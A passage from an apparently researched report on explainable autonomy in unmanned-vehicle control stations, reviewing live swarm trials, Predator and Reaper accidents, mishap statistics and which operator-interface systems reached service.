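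An explanation given after the link returns could also mislead the operator, who did not see the events, because a tidy account may make a bad decision look reasonable. Researchers could test this by cutting the link in a simulator for five minutes, having the agent make good changes to its plan in some runs and bad ones in others, and recording which changes operators approve afterwards. The agent should save the images it used for its main decisions so that the operator can ask for one and check it.

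Some vehicles never reconnect, so investigators have only what survives. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainians recovered an onboard computer from the wreckage with its object-recognition software unencrypted and readable. Such software can show what a drone was built to look for, but investigators would also need a record of its camera input to explain why it chose a particular target.

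## What have live trials with unmanned vehicles shown?

Live trials expose operators to problems that most simulations leave out, such as robot breakdowns, flat batteries and intermittent radio contact. Two trials, Autonomous Warrior 2018 in Australia and the last exercise of a US swarm programme in 2021, produced data about the operators as well as the machines. The organisers of both wanted to know whether one person could direct many vehicles, and they did not compare an agent that explained itself with one that didn't. The trials are still useful evidence about transparency because they show what operators needed to know about their agents when things went wrong.

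### IMPACT before the live trials

IMPACT, the US prototype in which an operator directs vehicles by calling plays, was first used with simulated vehicles. Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017) describe the station in *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)*. It combines software for assigning vehicles, planning their routes and recommending courses of action. They concluded that it helped one operator manage a dozen simulated vehicles on base-defence tasks.

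The task resembles the one in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, but that experiment changed only the display, whereas an evaluation of a whole station tests all its parts together. If an operator copes with 12 vehicles, the reason could be the plays, which save entering each route by hand, or the route planner, or the way the station presents its options. Someone deciding whether to pay for explanatory displays needs to know which of these helped.

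DCS, a contractor that develops tools of this kind for the Air Force's research laboratory, says on its website, in *Unmanned Systems*, that it validated them in simulated air-assault and base-defence missions. The participants included Army pilots and Air Force drone operators. Because DCS is describing its own work, this is reasonable evidence that these operators used the tools but weak evidence of how well the tools worked.

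Smith and Biggs explain in *Securing interoperable and integrated command and control of unmanned systems* that navies were interested because, in 2018, directing a mixed group of unmanned vehicles from a warship would have taken several operators per vehicle. Their British team was adding IMPACT to a Royal Navy demonstration system for the Australian trials, along with COMPACT, which automatically checks whether a proposed plan complies with policy.

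COMPACT offers another way to catch an agent's errors. Its automatic checks work even if the operator is too tired or busy to read the agent's reasons, but they can only enforce written rules. A plan could comply with every standing policy and still overlook a recent change in what the commander wants. Software could take over the operator's routine checks, and explanations could help the operator with the rest.

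### Seven experts at Jervis Bay

In November 2018, more than 100 scientists from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States tested a control system called AIM at Jervis Bay, on Australia's east coast. AIM joined 22 components from 14 organisations. *Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018* (Pongracic, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2019) reports that it enabled one operator to manage 17 unmanned vehicles. Six were live, and these included air, ground and sea vehicles.

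The team ran six live trials, in which the operator had to counter smugglers, protect a military unit or respond to an attack on a base. An experienced AIM operator sat at the controls while seven subject-matter experts watched, commented and rated the system. The experts took the controls themselves only in seven simulated trials, which each lasted an hour and contained 35 tasks.

On average, operators completed more than 92% of the mission. They took about 100 seconds to respond to an intruder and about 69 seconds to answer a question from the commander, and more than 95% of their answers were accurate. The experts rated situation awareness as high and workload as acceptable, although operators dropped some less important tasks.

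Pongracic and colleagues do not specify which trials these performance figures came from. They planned to collect performance data when the experts were at the controls, so the figures probably describe the simulated trials. If so, they measure how seven experts handled simulated vehicles for an hour, and the live trials mainly produced opinions.

Six of the seven experts saw great value in the concept, and six thought it could reduce the number of people needed. All seven thought it could speed up responses to new events. But the researchers did not report response times for the same missions with an older control station, so we cannot tell whether 100 seconds was an improvement.

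Ratings of trust and of teamwork with the system varied somewhat. The researchers suggested that the system was immature, that the experts did not fully understand it, or both. One expert wanted more time to learn the system's nuances and build proficiency and trust, which is reasonable after a week with a new control station. Learning was similarly unfinished in the student experiments.

### What the design could show about explanations

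AIM included a component called Narrative, which used a virtual human figure to brief operators and answer questions. On request, it explained a recommendation or plan, or reported where a piece of information came from. Another component recommended places to search, using intelligence reports and its own simulations of how a threat might behave. Working software generated these recommendations instead of presenting ones a researcher had scripted.

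That realism makes it harder to tell which advice was wrong. A researcher who scripts the advice knows which recommendations are wrong and can count how many of them participants accept. In a live trial, a search area can look like a bad choice because the threat happened to go elsewhere, or like a good one through luck. To measure how often operators rightly rejected advice, the Australian team would have needed to have each recommendation judged independently or to plant some errors deliberately.

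The trials also had no condition without explanations, so they could not show whether the explanations improved anyone's decisions. The varied trust ratings don't show this either, because an expert might have distrusted the system after reading a poor explanation or because they never asked for one. The trials could still show that an operator can run a station that offers explanations, and the experts could have pointed out explanations that were confusing or slow.

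The experts at the live trials also watched the system instead of operating it. They did not have to choose a plan before an intruder arrived, and the operator they watched knew the system's weaknesses. Both of these conditions probably made the system look easier to use.

The researchers had a logging tool that let them replay a mission soon after it ended. A record of each request for an explanation and the decision that followed would have shown whether operators asked for reasons when they were busy. In a fuller test, each expert would have run two simulated missions, one with Narrative switched off. Even then, a test with seven people would have had only about a one-in-six chance of detecting an effect of the size the Western Australian group planned for, so a trial this small is better suited to finding serious faults than to measuring a modest benefit.

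### A swarm in a mock town

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a programme called OFFSET to develop swarms of up to 250 small robots that would help infantry in cities. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) describe one team's results from the final exercise, held in November 2021 at an Army training town in Fort Campbell. They conclude that one person can supervise a mixed swarm of 100 robots.

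The operator, whom the team called the swarm commander, wore a virtual reality headset that showed the town as a tabletop model. The commander could launch a prepared mission plan or order a task such as surveying a building. Software called the dispatcher then chose suitable vehicles, which planned their own routes. The dispatcher is therefore an agent in this report's sense, although it mostly decided which vehicles to send.

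Two people who had helped develop the system took turns as commander. Both had been on the project for four years and used the interface for three to eight hours a week. Adams and colleagues explain that they had to use team members because of the costs, the safety risks and the unfinished technology. This matters for conclusions about transparency because a developer who knows how the dispatcher picks vehicles can often work out why it made a strange choice, which a soldier could not do. If even the developers were sometimes confused, ordinary crews would probably need more help.

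The conditions were harsher than in a laboratory. The team spent an average of 13.5 hours a day at the site, seven days a week, and worked from an unheated tent. In the cold, the commanders kept their hand controllers inside their clothes so that the devices would keep working. Shifts at the controls lasted only one to 3.5 hours. One commander's self-rated fatigue rose from 2 to 5 on a seven-point scale during each of two two-hour shifts. The same commander felt physically tired near the end of shifts longer than three hours, but thought that sitting down would have solved the problem. This is some evidence about tired operators, but the shifts were much shorter than a 12-hour Reaper shift.

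One commander sent the swarm's orders, but many other people kept it running. They swapped batteries, watched for safety hazards and revived robots that mock enemy devices had "neutralized." A team leader also sometimes told the commander which orders to give.

### How often was the commander overloaded?

Adams and colleagues collected data during 12 of the 20 shifts. The commander wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. A meter on the table measured noise. Neural networks used these readings to estimate mental, physical, listening and speaking effort. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers took their estimate of visual effort from a model of an earlier task in which one person supervised a single aircraft. They combined all five estimates into a score every five seconds and counted a score of 60 or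 more out of 100 as overload.

The score reached that threshold in 377 of 12,181 usable estimates (about 3%), or roughly half an hour in 17 hours, across eight of the 12 shifts. The longest unbroken period lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, while the commander was trying to give orders through a system that kept failing.

There is reason to doubt the 3% figure. Rain forced the team to hold four of the 12 shifts in a hotel conference room with only virtual vehicles. One of these had the highest share of overload estimates of any shift, about 9%, although the commander had only 26 virtual vehicles. Yet the commander's own workload ratings for that hour averaged lower than those for any other shift. The team had no speech recordings or usable noise readings from that day, so the chest strap apparently supplied the only real measurements. The commander may have been badly overloaded without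 noticing, but it seems more likely that the method was picking up something else, since Adams and colleagues acknowledge that stress and fatigue inflated some of their estimates of physical effort.

The missing eye tracker is a bigger problem for evaluating explanatory displays, whose main drawback is that they give the operator more to look at. The researchers used an average value for visual effort, so their score could not rise directly when the commander had more to read. A low overload figure from this method is therefore poor evidence that the commander could have handled more information on the display.

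During the shift on 16 November, the commander relied less on the robots' own problem-solving because distinguished visitors were watching. The commander rated their own stress at the maximum just before the start. Robots often blocked each other after a mass launch, and the commander would normally wait for them to resolve this themselves. With visitors watching, the commander stepped in early with new orders to get the swarm moving. About 16% of estimates reached overload during the visit, compared with 5% for the rest of the shift. Being watched does not explain all of this difference, because the visit coincided with the launch, which was busy anyway. Laboratory participants working alone do not face the pressure of an audience.

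### When one robot fails silently

While working on the OFFSET swarm interface, Walker and colleagues observed on several occasions that the failure of a single robot seriously affected the mission, mostly because it added to the operator's stress and demanded attention. Engineers often argue that a swarm can tolerate such losses because other robots take over, but the team found that this was only partly true for the operator.

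The worst failures were faults that the dispatcher did not detect but that the commander had guessed from a robot's earlier behaviour. If the commander asked for any five robots to survey a building, the dispatcher might include the faulty one. The commanders therefore began choosing robots by hand. Both found that this raised their workload, and one said that doing it repeatedly left them "red lined".

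In the experiment with fighter pilots, the pilots distrusted one faulty drone but kept trusting the other three. The swarm commanders also kept using the robots that worked, but they stopped relying on the dispatcher, the software that chose among the robots. They had good reason, because it could not tell which robots were broken. An explanation that listed only the camera type, battery level and distance behind the dispatcher's choice would not have restored that trust. It would have helped the commander to see that the dispatcher had no information about the fault.

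Poor connections made failures harder to recognise. The robots used a mobile-phone network (LTE) and needed a clear line of sight to its base station, so they sometimes lost contact. When a robot stopped moving on the display, the commander had to guess whether it had crashed, broken down or lost its connection. At one point, the team kept giving orders while the positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date.

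Orders could also fail without the commander being notified, sometimes because a robot was still carrying out a more important one. The developers then let the commander hover over a robot to see its queued tasks. They also put an icon above robots that reported certain faults, to warn the commander not to include them in a new order.

In the SAT model, the fault icon is Level 1 information about the agent's current state, and the task list is close to Level 2 because it gives the reason for a delay. Both are much simpler than the explanations in most experiments. Laboratory displays usually explain why an agent ranks one plan above another, on the assumption that the vehicles can carry out either. But the swarm commanders often needed to know whether a robot had received its order and could move.

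The display in the exercise also failed to show uncertainty. It drew a fixed ring around each mock hazard to show how close a robot could safely go, but walls and reflections changed the range of the hazard's radio signal, and robots sometimes "died" at distances that looked safe. Walker and colleagues proposed a ring that would change as the system learned from these losses. This would show uncertainty where the commander was already looking, without adding a separate explanation to read.

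### The developers' lessons

Walker and colleagues designed the interface mainly for commanding large groups, because they expected the automation to handle individual robots. This worked well early in a mission, when the commander could send out many robots with a few actions. Later, as failures mounted and the remaining targets needed precise positioning, the commander often had to move robots one at a time. The developers concluded that they should probably have designed the controls for individual robots first, then added group commands as the automation improved.

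Sound was less useful than the developers had hoped. The interface announced failed orders aloud and played tones for other events, but the commander was already talking to colleagues in a noisy room and frequently ignored the audio. An alert that would wake a drowsy operator on a quiet night shift could go unheard in a busy control room. Speech recognition did so badly in the field that the developers stopped using it for commands.

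Both commanders worked at once in the final shift, dividing the town in half and calling out to each other near the boundary. Each could see the other's orders, but the system did not record what those orders were meant to achieve. One commander thought sharing the job lowered their workload, while the other thought it raised theirs, partly because it was hard to tell who had caused what near the boundary. The developers suggested recording the goal behind a series of orders so that a second operator could take over without a long conversation.

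The people who drew these lessons were assessing their own system, although they were frank about its failures. Commanders gave 147 orders per shift in the final exercise, compared with 33 in an earlier one. The evaluators attributed the increase to improvements in the interface, but the final exercise was also longer and gave the commanders more practice, so the interface may explain only part of it.

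### Putting the trials side by side

| Sessions | Who operated | For how long | Data link | Was transparency varied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Warrior, live | An experienced operator of the system | Six trials, length not reported | Links to six live vehicles, quality not reported | No |
| Autonomous Warrior, simulated | Seven subject-matter experts | One hour per trial | Simulated vehicles | No |
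| OFFSET, at the training town | Two system developers | 1 to 3.5 hours | Mobile-phone network with repeated failures | No, though developers changed the displays between and during exercises |
| OFFSET, in the hotel | The same two developers | About an hour | Virtual vehicles only | No |

In the Australian trials, outside experts controlled simulated vehicles. OFFSET used real robots over a poor communications link, but its operators had built the system. Neither had a professional crew work a full shift with live vehicles. The differences in people, task, conditions and agent between the laboratory and the control station therefore remain largely untested in combination.

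OFFSET also made the important task of recognising targets and hazards artificially easy by representing them with printed tags that a robot's camera could read, much like barcodes. Adams and colleagues point out that a system that has to recognise real objects would make more false identifications or have to show how confident it was, and that either could increase the operator's workload.

A British trial on Salisbury Plain used automatic recognition of that more realistic kind. According to ASDNews' *Successful Trial Paves the Way for Improved Reconnaissance* (2025), one operator in a crewed vehicle commanded a drone and two ground vehicles, whose software detected and classified threats and relayed them to the operator. With three vehicles instead of a hundred, the operator may have time to examine a doubtful classification. A trial of this size could begin to test whether a confidence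 figure or a list of reasons would help, provided that the organisers know what each target is and include some that the software gets wrong.

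## What have human-factors specialists criticised in fielded drone control stations?

Human-factors specialists, who study how well equipment suits the people using it, have drawn much of their criticism of American Predator and Reaper stations from investigators' reports on lost aircraft. Most of the faults are basic, such as a lever that does two jobs or a single alarm tone for every emergency. None of the accidents below involved an agent that recommended plans, although the aircraft could fly a programmed route without the crew when the data link failed. The accidents are still a good test of how many problems in a real station an explanatory display could have prevented.

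### Two consoles and a lever with two jobs

A Predator or Reaper crew sits at two nearly identical consoles, normally with the pilot on the left and the sensor operator, who works the camera, on the right. Each console has a head-up display, on which the pilot can show flight readings, and head-down displays crowded with engine data and warnings. A row of levers sits beside the displays.

Either console can fly the aircraft, so the crew can carry on if one fails. The levers change their function accordingly. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board to the border agency that flew the Predator B (the manufacturer's name for the Reaper), explains what this means for the "condition lever":

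| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console working the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to reduce drag | Narrows the iris |

Sensor operators usually leave the lever in the middle, a position that stops the engine if the crew transfers control to their console without moving the lever first.

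The station's history helps explain how such a design reached crews. The Predator began as a technology demonstration and entered the Air Force's inventory in 1995. Nullmeyer, Herz and colleagues (2007), in *Birds of Prey*, point out that many drones went straight from development into operations without the usual acquisition process. Annual Predator flight hours rose from under 3,000 in 1997 to almost 60,000 in 2006, yet the Air Force could meet only about a third of requests for Predator surveillance. With demand that high, it must have been hard to justify grounding aircraft to rebuild a console that mostly worked.

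### Nogales, 25 April 2006

A Predator B on a night patrol of the Mexican border crashed near Nogales, Arizona, within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt. US Customs and Border Protection owned the aircraft, and the manufacturer, General Atomics, supplied the pilot. He had flown 519 hours on the original Predator, which has no condition lever, but only 27 on the Predator B. An instructor was supposed to be in the station with him but was in another building.

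The consoles had already locked up twice that day before take-off. Technicians swapped the main processor boards between the two consoles, which the NTSB noted may only have moved the fault to the backup. The station's log showed nine lockups in three months. Staff had come to treat them as routine and cleared them by switching the power off and on.

According to SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*, an extract from the factual accident report, the pilot took over at 3 am, after an earlier turn at the controls that evening. Soon afterwards a screen on his console went blank, then came back with the aircraft's data frozen. He told the border agent at the camera console that he needed to switch positions, and the agent left the station. The pilot checked two settings on the second console but not its levers, which the procedure required him to match to those on the first console before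 transferring control. The procedure also required a technician to help him through the checklist. He later said he had been in a "hurry".

The condition lever on the second console was in the middle. When control moved across, the fuel valve closed and the engine stopped.

Nothing made it obvious that the engine had stopped. The second console's head-up display was not showing engine readings, because the camera operator does not need them. The head-down display did show engine data, but among several other highlighted warnings that were not ordered by urgency. An alarm sounded, but the station used the same tone for every fault, and the avionics technician thought the aircraft had lost its satellite connection. He may have been right, since the aircraft switched off its satellite equipment to save battery power once the engine had stopped, but he could not tell from the tone that the lost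 connection was only a symptom.

The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but could not tell why, or whether the second console had also locked up. He turned off the ground data terminal, which provides the radio link, so that the aircraft would begin its lost-link routine and climb to 15,000 feet. With its engine stopped, the aircraft instead sank below the station's line of sight, and he could not regain contact. Recorded data later showed that the second console had been working normally. The NTSB concluded that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had recognised the failure quickly.

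In July 2004, a Coast Guard crew nearly lost a very similar aircraft when they switched positions and accidentally cut the fuel, but they restarted the engine.

### A better pilot or a better lever?

The NTSB named the skipped checklist and the missing instructor as the probable cause, but the first of its 17 recommendations to the border agency was to have General Atomics change the system to prevent inadvertent engine shutdowns. A lockout proposed after the crash would block the transfer of control while the levers' positions did not match. The NTSB could not say whether it worked, because the agency and the manufacturer had not released the details.

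In *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, Carrigan, Long and colleagues prefer the lockout to more training, arguing that people will sometimes skip a step and designers should allow for it. They class the accident as mode confusion, in which a system behaves differently from what its user expects because the user has overlooked the state it is in. They also found that the aircraft could relight its own engine only with a satellite signal, but losing the engine made it switch off its satellite equipment, so the relight was unavailable when it was needed.

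They criticise the NTSB for concentrating on the people nearest the accident and missing the organisations behind them. This criticism seems overstated, because the NTSB listed the unrepaired lockups, the manufacturer's poor maintenance procedures and the agency's weak oversight as factors in the crash, and discussed them over several pages. The two analyses differ more in emphasis than in their accounts of what happened.

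The case for a lockout is strong in the Nogales example because no pilot would want to transfer control and stop the engine in the same movement. A lockout is harder to justify when the action it blocks is sometimes right. If both consoles were failing, for example, a pilot might reasonably want to take control at once and set the levers afterwards. A designer would have to provide an override for such cases, and crews can get into the habit of using overrides.

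### The same lever at Syracuse

On 25 June 2020 a Reaper took off from Syracuse, New York. At about 150 feet the pilot meant to push the flap lever forward to retract the flaps. Instead he pulled the condition lever back to its middle position, which cut off the fuel. The two levers were about an inch apart, the same colour and unlabelled.

Aerossurance's *USAF MQ-9A Reaper Lever Confusion*, a safety consultancy's account of the Air Force inquiry, describes what followed. The head-up display immediately showed the warning "Check Condition Lever". The crew realised the engine had failed and began the emergency procedure, but the pilot was still confusing the levers. He pulled the flap lever all the way back, which fully lowered the flaps and added drag. The aircraft hit the ground 21 seconds after losing power.

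Unlike the Nogales pilot, who had no clear cue, the Syracuse pilot had a text warning that named the right lever, but the aircraft was still lost. A text warning helps only if the pilot has time to read it and match it to the correct piece of hardware, and these levers gave little help with the matching. Inexperience is not a good explanation either, because the Syracuse pilot was an instructor with more than 2,600 flying hours on the Reaper and Predator combined.

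The Air Force board named the pilot's mistake as the cause and the console's design as a substantial contributing factor. It said an inexperienced, tired or confused crew member could easily mistake one lever for the other. Aerossurance found it odd that the board did not discuss design standards or the levers' different shapes, which are meant to let a pilot tell them apart by touch. The board also identified no failings by supervisors or the wider organisation. It could usefully have asked why the levers still had no guard after the Nogales crash.

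### When the station is set up for another aircraft

A shared station can also be set up incorrectly, because crews have to configure it for the aircraft they are about to fly. On 5 December 2012, a Reaper crashed in Nevada after technicians and crew had changed its station over from the smaller Predator. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, the throttle settings were wrong, so any throttle position except fully forward commanded reverse thrust once the pilot switched off the autopilot's altitude hold.

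The pilot thought something was wrong with the engine and turned for home, but the engine was following the station's commands. The aircraft slowed until it stalled (its wings no longer produced enough lift), and it hit the ground less than a minute after the link failed. The board blamed the faulty setup, the pilot's failure to run the checklists that would have caught it, and the stall. Its human-factors findings also included instrumentation and sensory feedback.

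A pilot on board would probably have felt the deceleration, but a pilot in a control station has to infer it from numbers, and these numbers were also consistent with a broken engine. If the screen had displayed "Reverse thrust commanded", he might have pushed the throttle fully forward, which would have ended the problem.

Something similar happened to another Reaper, which had to divert to a second launch-and-recovery crew after its starter-generator failed. That crew had not calibrated its station to fly the MQ-9A, so a pilot had to steer the aircraft into the ground in an unpopulated area. A U.S. Air Force board named the calibration failure as the cause. Checklists are meant to prevent such mistakes, but they also take attention. Air Force Times reported that a Reaper pilot in Nevada, who had just taken control from the launch crew, set the power too low for level flight. He missed the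 signs of a stall because he was busy with checklist procedures.

### An automatic go-around at Kanoya

The accident with most to say about agents happened at Kanoya Air Base in Japan on 22 August 2023. The crew had planned an automatic landing, but the aircraft was too high on its approach, so the pilot landed it by hand. It touched down normally and he pulled the throttle back to idle. Then the command link failed. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on the accident gives the timing:

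| Time after touchdown | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | The aircraft loses the command link. Its software sets full power to take off again and get clear of the ground |
| 12 seconds | It leaves the runway. The pilot's throttle is still at idle |
| 18 seconds | The link returns, control passes back to the pilot automatically, and the engine drops to idle |
| 22 seconds | The aircraft stalls |
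| 29 seconds | The pilot pushes the throttle fully forward and raises the nose too steeply, which deepens the stall |
| 33 seconds | It hits the runway |

No one was hurt, but the Air Force lost an aircraft worth $21.5 million.

The automation worked as its designers intended at each step. It flew the aircraft away from the ground when the link was lost and gave control back to the pilot when the link returned. The pilot's throttle was at idle, which became dangerous once the link was restored. Squadron procedure anticipated this. After losing the link, the pilot should have matched the throttle to the automation's full power or switched off the ground terminal so that the aircraft would keep flying itself. The sensor operator should have checked the settings.

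The station had signalled the lost link with a loud beep, a red message, and a change in the camera picture from daylight to infrared. The board concluded from recordings in the station that the crew saw the aircraft going around but did not realise that the lost-link software was flying it. The alerts indicated that a link had failed, but the crew had to remember what the software would do next and which throttle setting would apply when it stopped.

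An explanatory display would have been useful during the 15 seconds without a link. It could have read: "Aircraft climbing on its own at full power. Your throttle is at idle and takes effect when the link returns." The first sentence is Level 1 of the SAT model, and the second is a projection, which belongs in Level 3. The station could have displayed it without any explanation from the aircraft, since it had the throttle's position and could have stored the rule.

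The explanation might still have failed, because the crew had already missed three cues and a fourth would have competed with them. Designers could also have made the aircraft keep its automatic climb until the pilot's throttle matched, which would have kept even a crew who noticed nothing safe. As at Nogales, it may be better to change how the system behaves and use the explanation as a backup.

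### What the mishap studies counted

Nullmeyer and colleagues reviewed all 30 of the Air Force's Class A Predator mishaps (those with over $1 million of damage or a death) from fiscal years 1997 to 2006, so their findings don't rest on crashes chosen to suit an argument. Safety analysts had checked each mishap against a list of about 360 human factors and rated every factor they found from 0 (present but irrelevant) to 4 (a cause). Nullmeyer and colleagues added up the ratings and read the accompanying narratives.

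Analysts attributed nine of the first 15 mishaps, up to 2003, mainly to equipment, and interface problems were among the causes of four of the other six. They attributed 12 of the next 15 to operators, two to maintenance staff and only one to equipment. Interface problems were still a cause or major factor in almost half of these later mishaps, but usually by contributing to an operator's error.

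Meanwhile the mishap rate more than halved, from 23 per 100,000 flying hours to under 11. This is good news about the whole system and is compatible with a poor interface. Almost half of 11 is about five, so mishaps in which the interface played a substantial part were still happening at about five per 100,000 hours. The Air Force's rate for aircraft of all kinds, from all causes, was just under two. (These figures are two decades old, and nobody should take them for the Reaper's rate today.)

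Other reviews from the period reached startlingly different conclusions about how often people were to blame. Nullmeyer and colleagues collected the figures:

| Review | What it counted | Share involving human error or human factors |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Secretary of Defense, 2003 | Sources of system failure, original Predator | 16% |
| Defense Science Board, 2004 | Drone mishaps | 17% |
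| Williams for the US aviation regulator, 2004 | Class A Predator mishaps | 67% |
| Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable, 2005 | Mishaps across the US services to fiscal year 2003 | 68% |

Part of the gap comes from differences in the samples. Some analysts took only the most serious mishaps, some included less costly ones, and some did not specify. How the question is worded probably matters as much. An engine failure that a crew then mishandles counts as equipment if a reviewer has to put each crash under one heading, but as human if the question is whether human factors played any causal part. Tvaryanas and his co-authors used HFACS, a scheme that covers causes at four levels from the operator's act up to the organisation, so they unsurprisingly found people involved more often.

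Mishap rates also differed too much between the services for an average to be very informative. Up to 2003, the Navy and Marine Corps Pioneer had 334 mishaps per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 55 for the Army's Hunter and 32 for the Predator.

### Which faults would transparency have addressed?

The documented faults fall roughly into poor controls and layout, hidden machine states, and failures of training or crew discipline. Most accidents involve more than one fault, so the table lists the one that seems to have mattered most and the fix that looks most promising. Both columns are judgements that the investigators might not share.

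| Accident | Main fault | Most promising fix | What a transparent display could have added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nogales, 2006 | Controls: one lever, two functions | Refuse the transfer until the levers match | That the fuel valve was closed, and that the aircraft could not climb |
| Nevada, 2012 | Hidden state: station set up wrongly | Check the settings automatically before handover | That the throttle was commanding reverse thrust |
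| Syracuse, 2020 | Controls: two similar levers an inch apart | A guard, a label and more space | Very little, as the correct warning was already showing |
| Kanoya, 2023 | Hidden state: who had control, and what would happen next | Keep the automatic climb until the throttle matches | That the idle throttle would take effect when the link returned |
| Nevada, stall after handover | Crew: attention on the checklist | A simpler handover, and practice | Little beyond a better low-speed warning |

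Where a display could have helped, the crews mostly needed to see the state of the machine, as did the OFFSET swarm commanders. Most laboratory displays give the reasons for a plan, which none of these crews lacked.

The Nogales accident is closer to a laboratory task than it first appears, because the pilot chose to trust an automatic routine with a problem he did not understand, and he was wrong about the result. A display that showed "no engine power: aircraft will descend" when he made that decision would have given him a reason to stop and check the engine. The NTSB also found wider confusion about the lost-link routine. Pilots did not know the path the aircraft would fly at first, and one did not understand that he had to update the routine's altitude setting as the aircraft moved away from the airfield. Carrigan and colleagues would have the software update that setting automatically.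 That would relieve the pilot of a chore, but the automation would then be changing one more setting out of sight, so the crew would need to see the new value.

In the 30 mishaps that Nullmeyer and colleagues reviewed, analysts cited automation in four, twice as a cause and twice as a contributing factor. They cited inadequate written procedures in 11, attention fixed on too few things in nine and functional design in eight. Some mishaps attributed to those other factors may also have involved a machine state that nobody could see. Even so, if the Air Force could have funded only one improvement in 2006 to reduce Predator crashes, explanations from the automation would not have been the obvious choice.

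Mishap reports are weak evidence against the value of transparency to crews, because they record damaged aircraft, whereas the experiments measured whether people accepted bad recommendations. If a crew searches the wrong valley all night because an agent misjudged where to look, the aircraft comes home undamaged and no safety board hears about it. Accidents are good evidence of what damages aircraft in stations with little decision-making software, but they provide almost no evidence of the harm caused by bad advice.

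### What defenders of the stations can reply

Wartime need is a serious defence of the early design. Forces in Iraq and Afghanistan wanted far more surveillance than they could get, and waiting several years for a better console would have meant fewer flights. It also mattered that a Predator crash did not kill its pilot. But the argument gets weaker with time. It justifies sending an awkward console to war in 2001 much better than it justifies two unguarded, unlabelled levers at a training unit in New York in 2020.

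Defenders can also say that new aircraft generally crash more. Nullmeyer and colleagues compared the Predator with the F-16 fighter, starting each from the first year in which crews flew more than 5,000 hours. Their crash rates fell in much the same way, and the F-16's later came close to the Air Force average. The Predator's high early rate is therefore weak evidence that its control station was unusually bad. The comparison doesn't show that the station was good, since two new aircraft can crash at similar rates for different reasons.

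Training could have been much better. Nullmeyer and colleagues found that the later mishaps involved gaps in skill and knowledge much more often than the earlier ones. By 2006 at least half of new sensor operators came straight from basic training, and until shortly before then pilots and sensor operators could not train together as crews in the simulators. An untrained crew will struggle with any station. But the Syracuse pilot was experienced, and so was the Kanoya pilot, who had more than 1,500 hours on the Reaper. Practice makes slips of the hand rarer but does not eliminate them, and it can even help a person perform the wrong movement fluently.

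Automatic landing should help more directly. Every Class A landing mishap in the Predator review happened between 2004 and 2006. Most were hard, bounced landings in which the pilot had a narrow view and delayed controls. Software that lands the aircraft removes much of that difficulty, but problems can still arise when a crew abandons an automatic landing. At Kanoya, the crew did so at the last moment, and the aircraft's return to manual control then depended on a rule the pilot had to remember. Crews will also have less practice at landing by hand as they do it less often.

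The most general reply is that causes look clearer after a crash than they did in the station. An investigator knows which warning mattered, while the crew had to pick it out from everything else. Hindsight can make a design look as foolish as a pilot. It also affects the codes that later researchers count. The Kanoya board recorded an "overlooked" warning, which in the Pentagon's scheme means that someone understood a warning correctly but put it aside for something more urgent. Yet the board also found that the crew did not know the lost-link software had taken over. A researcher counting codes would classify the accident as crew error and miss the hidden mode, which appears only in the narrative.

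## What has reached the control stations that crews use?

While crews flew with the consoles that accident investigators criticised, researchers and rival companies were building other consoles, but few of those have a public record of regular use. Research on how people use automation did reach service in two cases, a fighter's collision-avoidance system and a standard for drone traffic displays. Neither closely resembles the text boxes and bar graphs used in the transparency experiments.

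### Four stages

This section separates four stages, because a press release can describe almost any trial as a success in the field. In a demonstration, developers show that a system works, either in a simulator or with real vehicles for a few days. At the prototype stage, members of a unit use the system for their own work, usually with the developers close by. A funded programme in service has a budget for equipment, training and repairs, and it continues after the inventors have moved on. A requirement in a standard obliges every manufacturer claiming compliance to provide a function.

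Systems do not always pass through the stages in this order. For example, a standard can require a display that few crews have yet, and an air force can buy a display that no standard mentions.

| System | What it is | Furthest stage with public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| IMPACT | Station for directing mixed vehicles by calling plays | Demonstration |
| Vigilant Spirit | Station for controlling several aircraft | Prototype, used in Air Force training and research |
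| Project BOAR | System for directing small drones around air bases | Demonstration that included some real tasks |
| CaSHMI | Navy interface for mixed unmanned vehicles | Demonstration, with a planned move into two programmes |
| Raytheon's universal control system | Proposed replacement for the Predator's station | Product without a buyer in 2007 |
| Block 30 | Station for the Reaper | In service |
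| Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System | F-16 software that steers the aircraft away from the ground | In service since 2014 |
| Detect-and-avoid display | Display that helps a drone pilot keep clear of other aircraft | Requirement in a standard |

The table may place some systems too low. Several entries are based on documents that the Air Force cleared for public release, and classified use of the same software would not appear in them.

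### IMPACT after the Australian trials

IMPACT ran on software called Fusion, which the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed between 2014 and 2018 for experiments on how people work with autonomous systems. In *Fusion Framework*, Rowe, Spriggs and colleagues (2018) explain that they wanted developers to be able to replace any part of the interface, and the software to record the state of every component about 30 times a second so that people could review what had happened. These features suit research well, but a squadron would probably prefer a station whose interface stays the same and a contractor to repair it.

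Rowe and colleagues reported that it was hard to build lasting software in a laboratory. New requirements arrived in the middle of a development cycle, and developers forgot or postponed the old ones. Their branch had several testbeds but no common framework, which made it difficult to move ideas between testbeds or share them outside the branch.

In *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface*, Frost, Ruff and Behymer (2022) still called IMPACT a prototype. They were redesigning its Task Manager, a window that lists what an operator and any teammates have to do. In an earlier evaluation, 24 people used it, half with a human teammate and half with an autonomous one. The participants rated its look and feel at 4.4 out of 5 but wanted to see, without opening a second window, whether a task was finished. The redesign adds a bar under each task that fills as the work is done.

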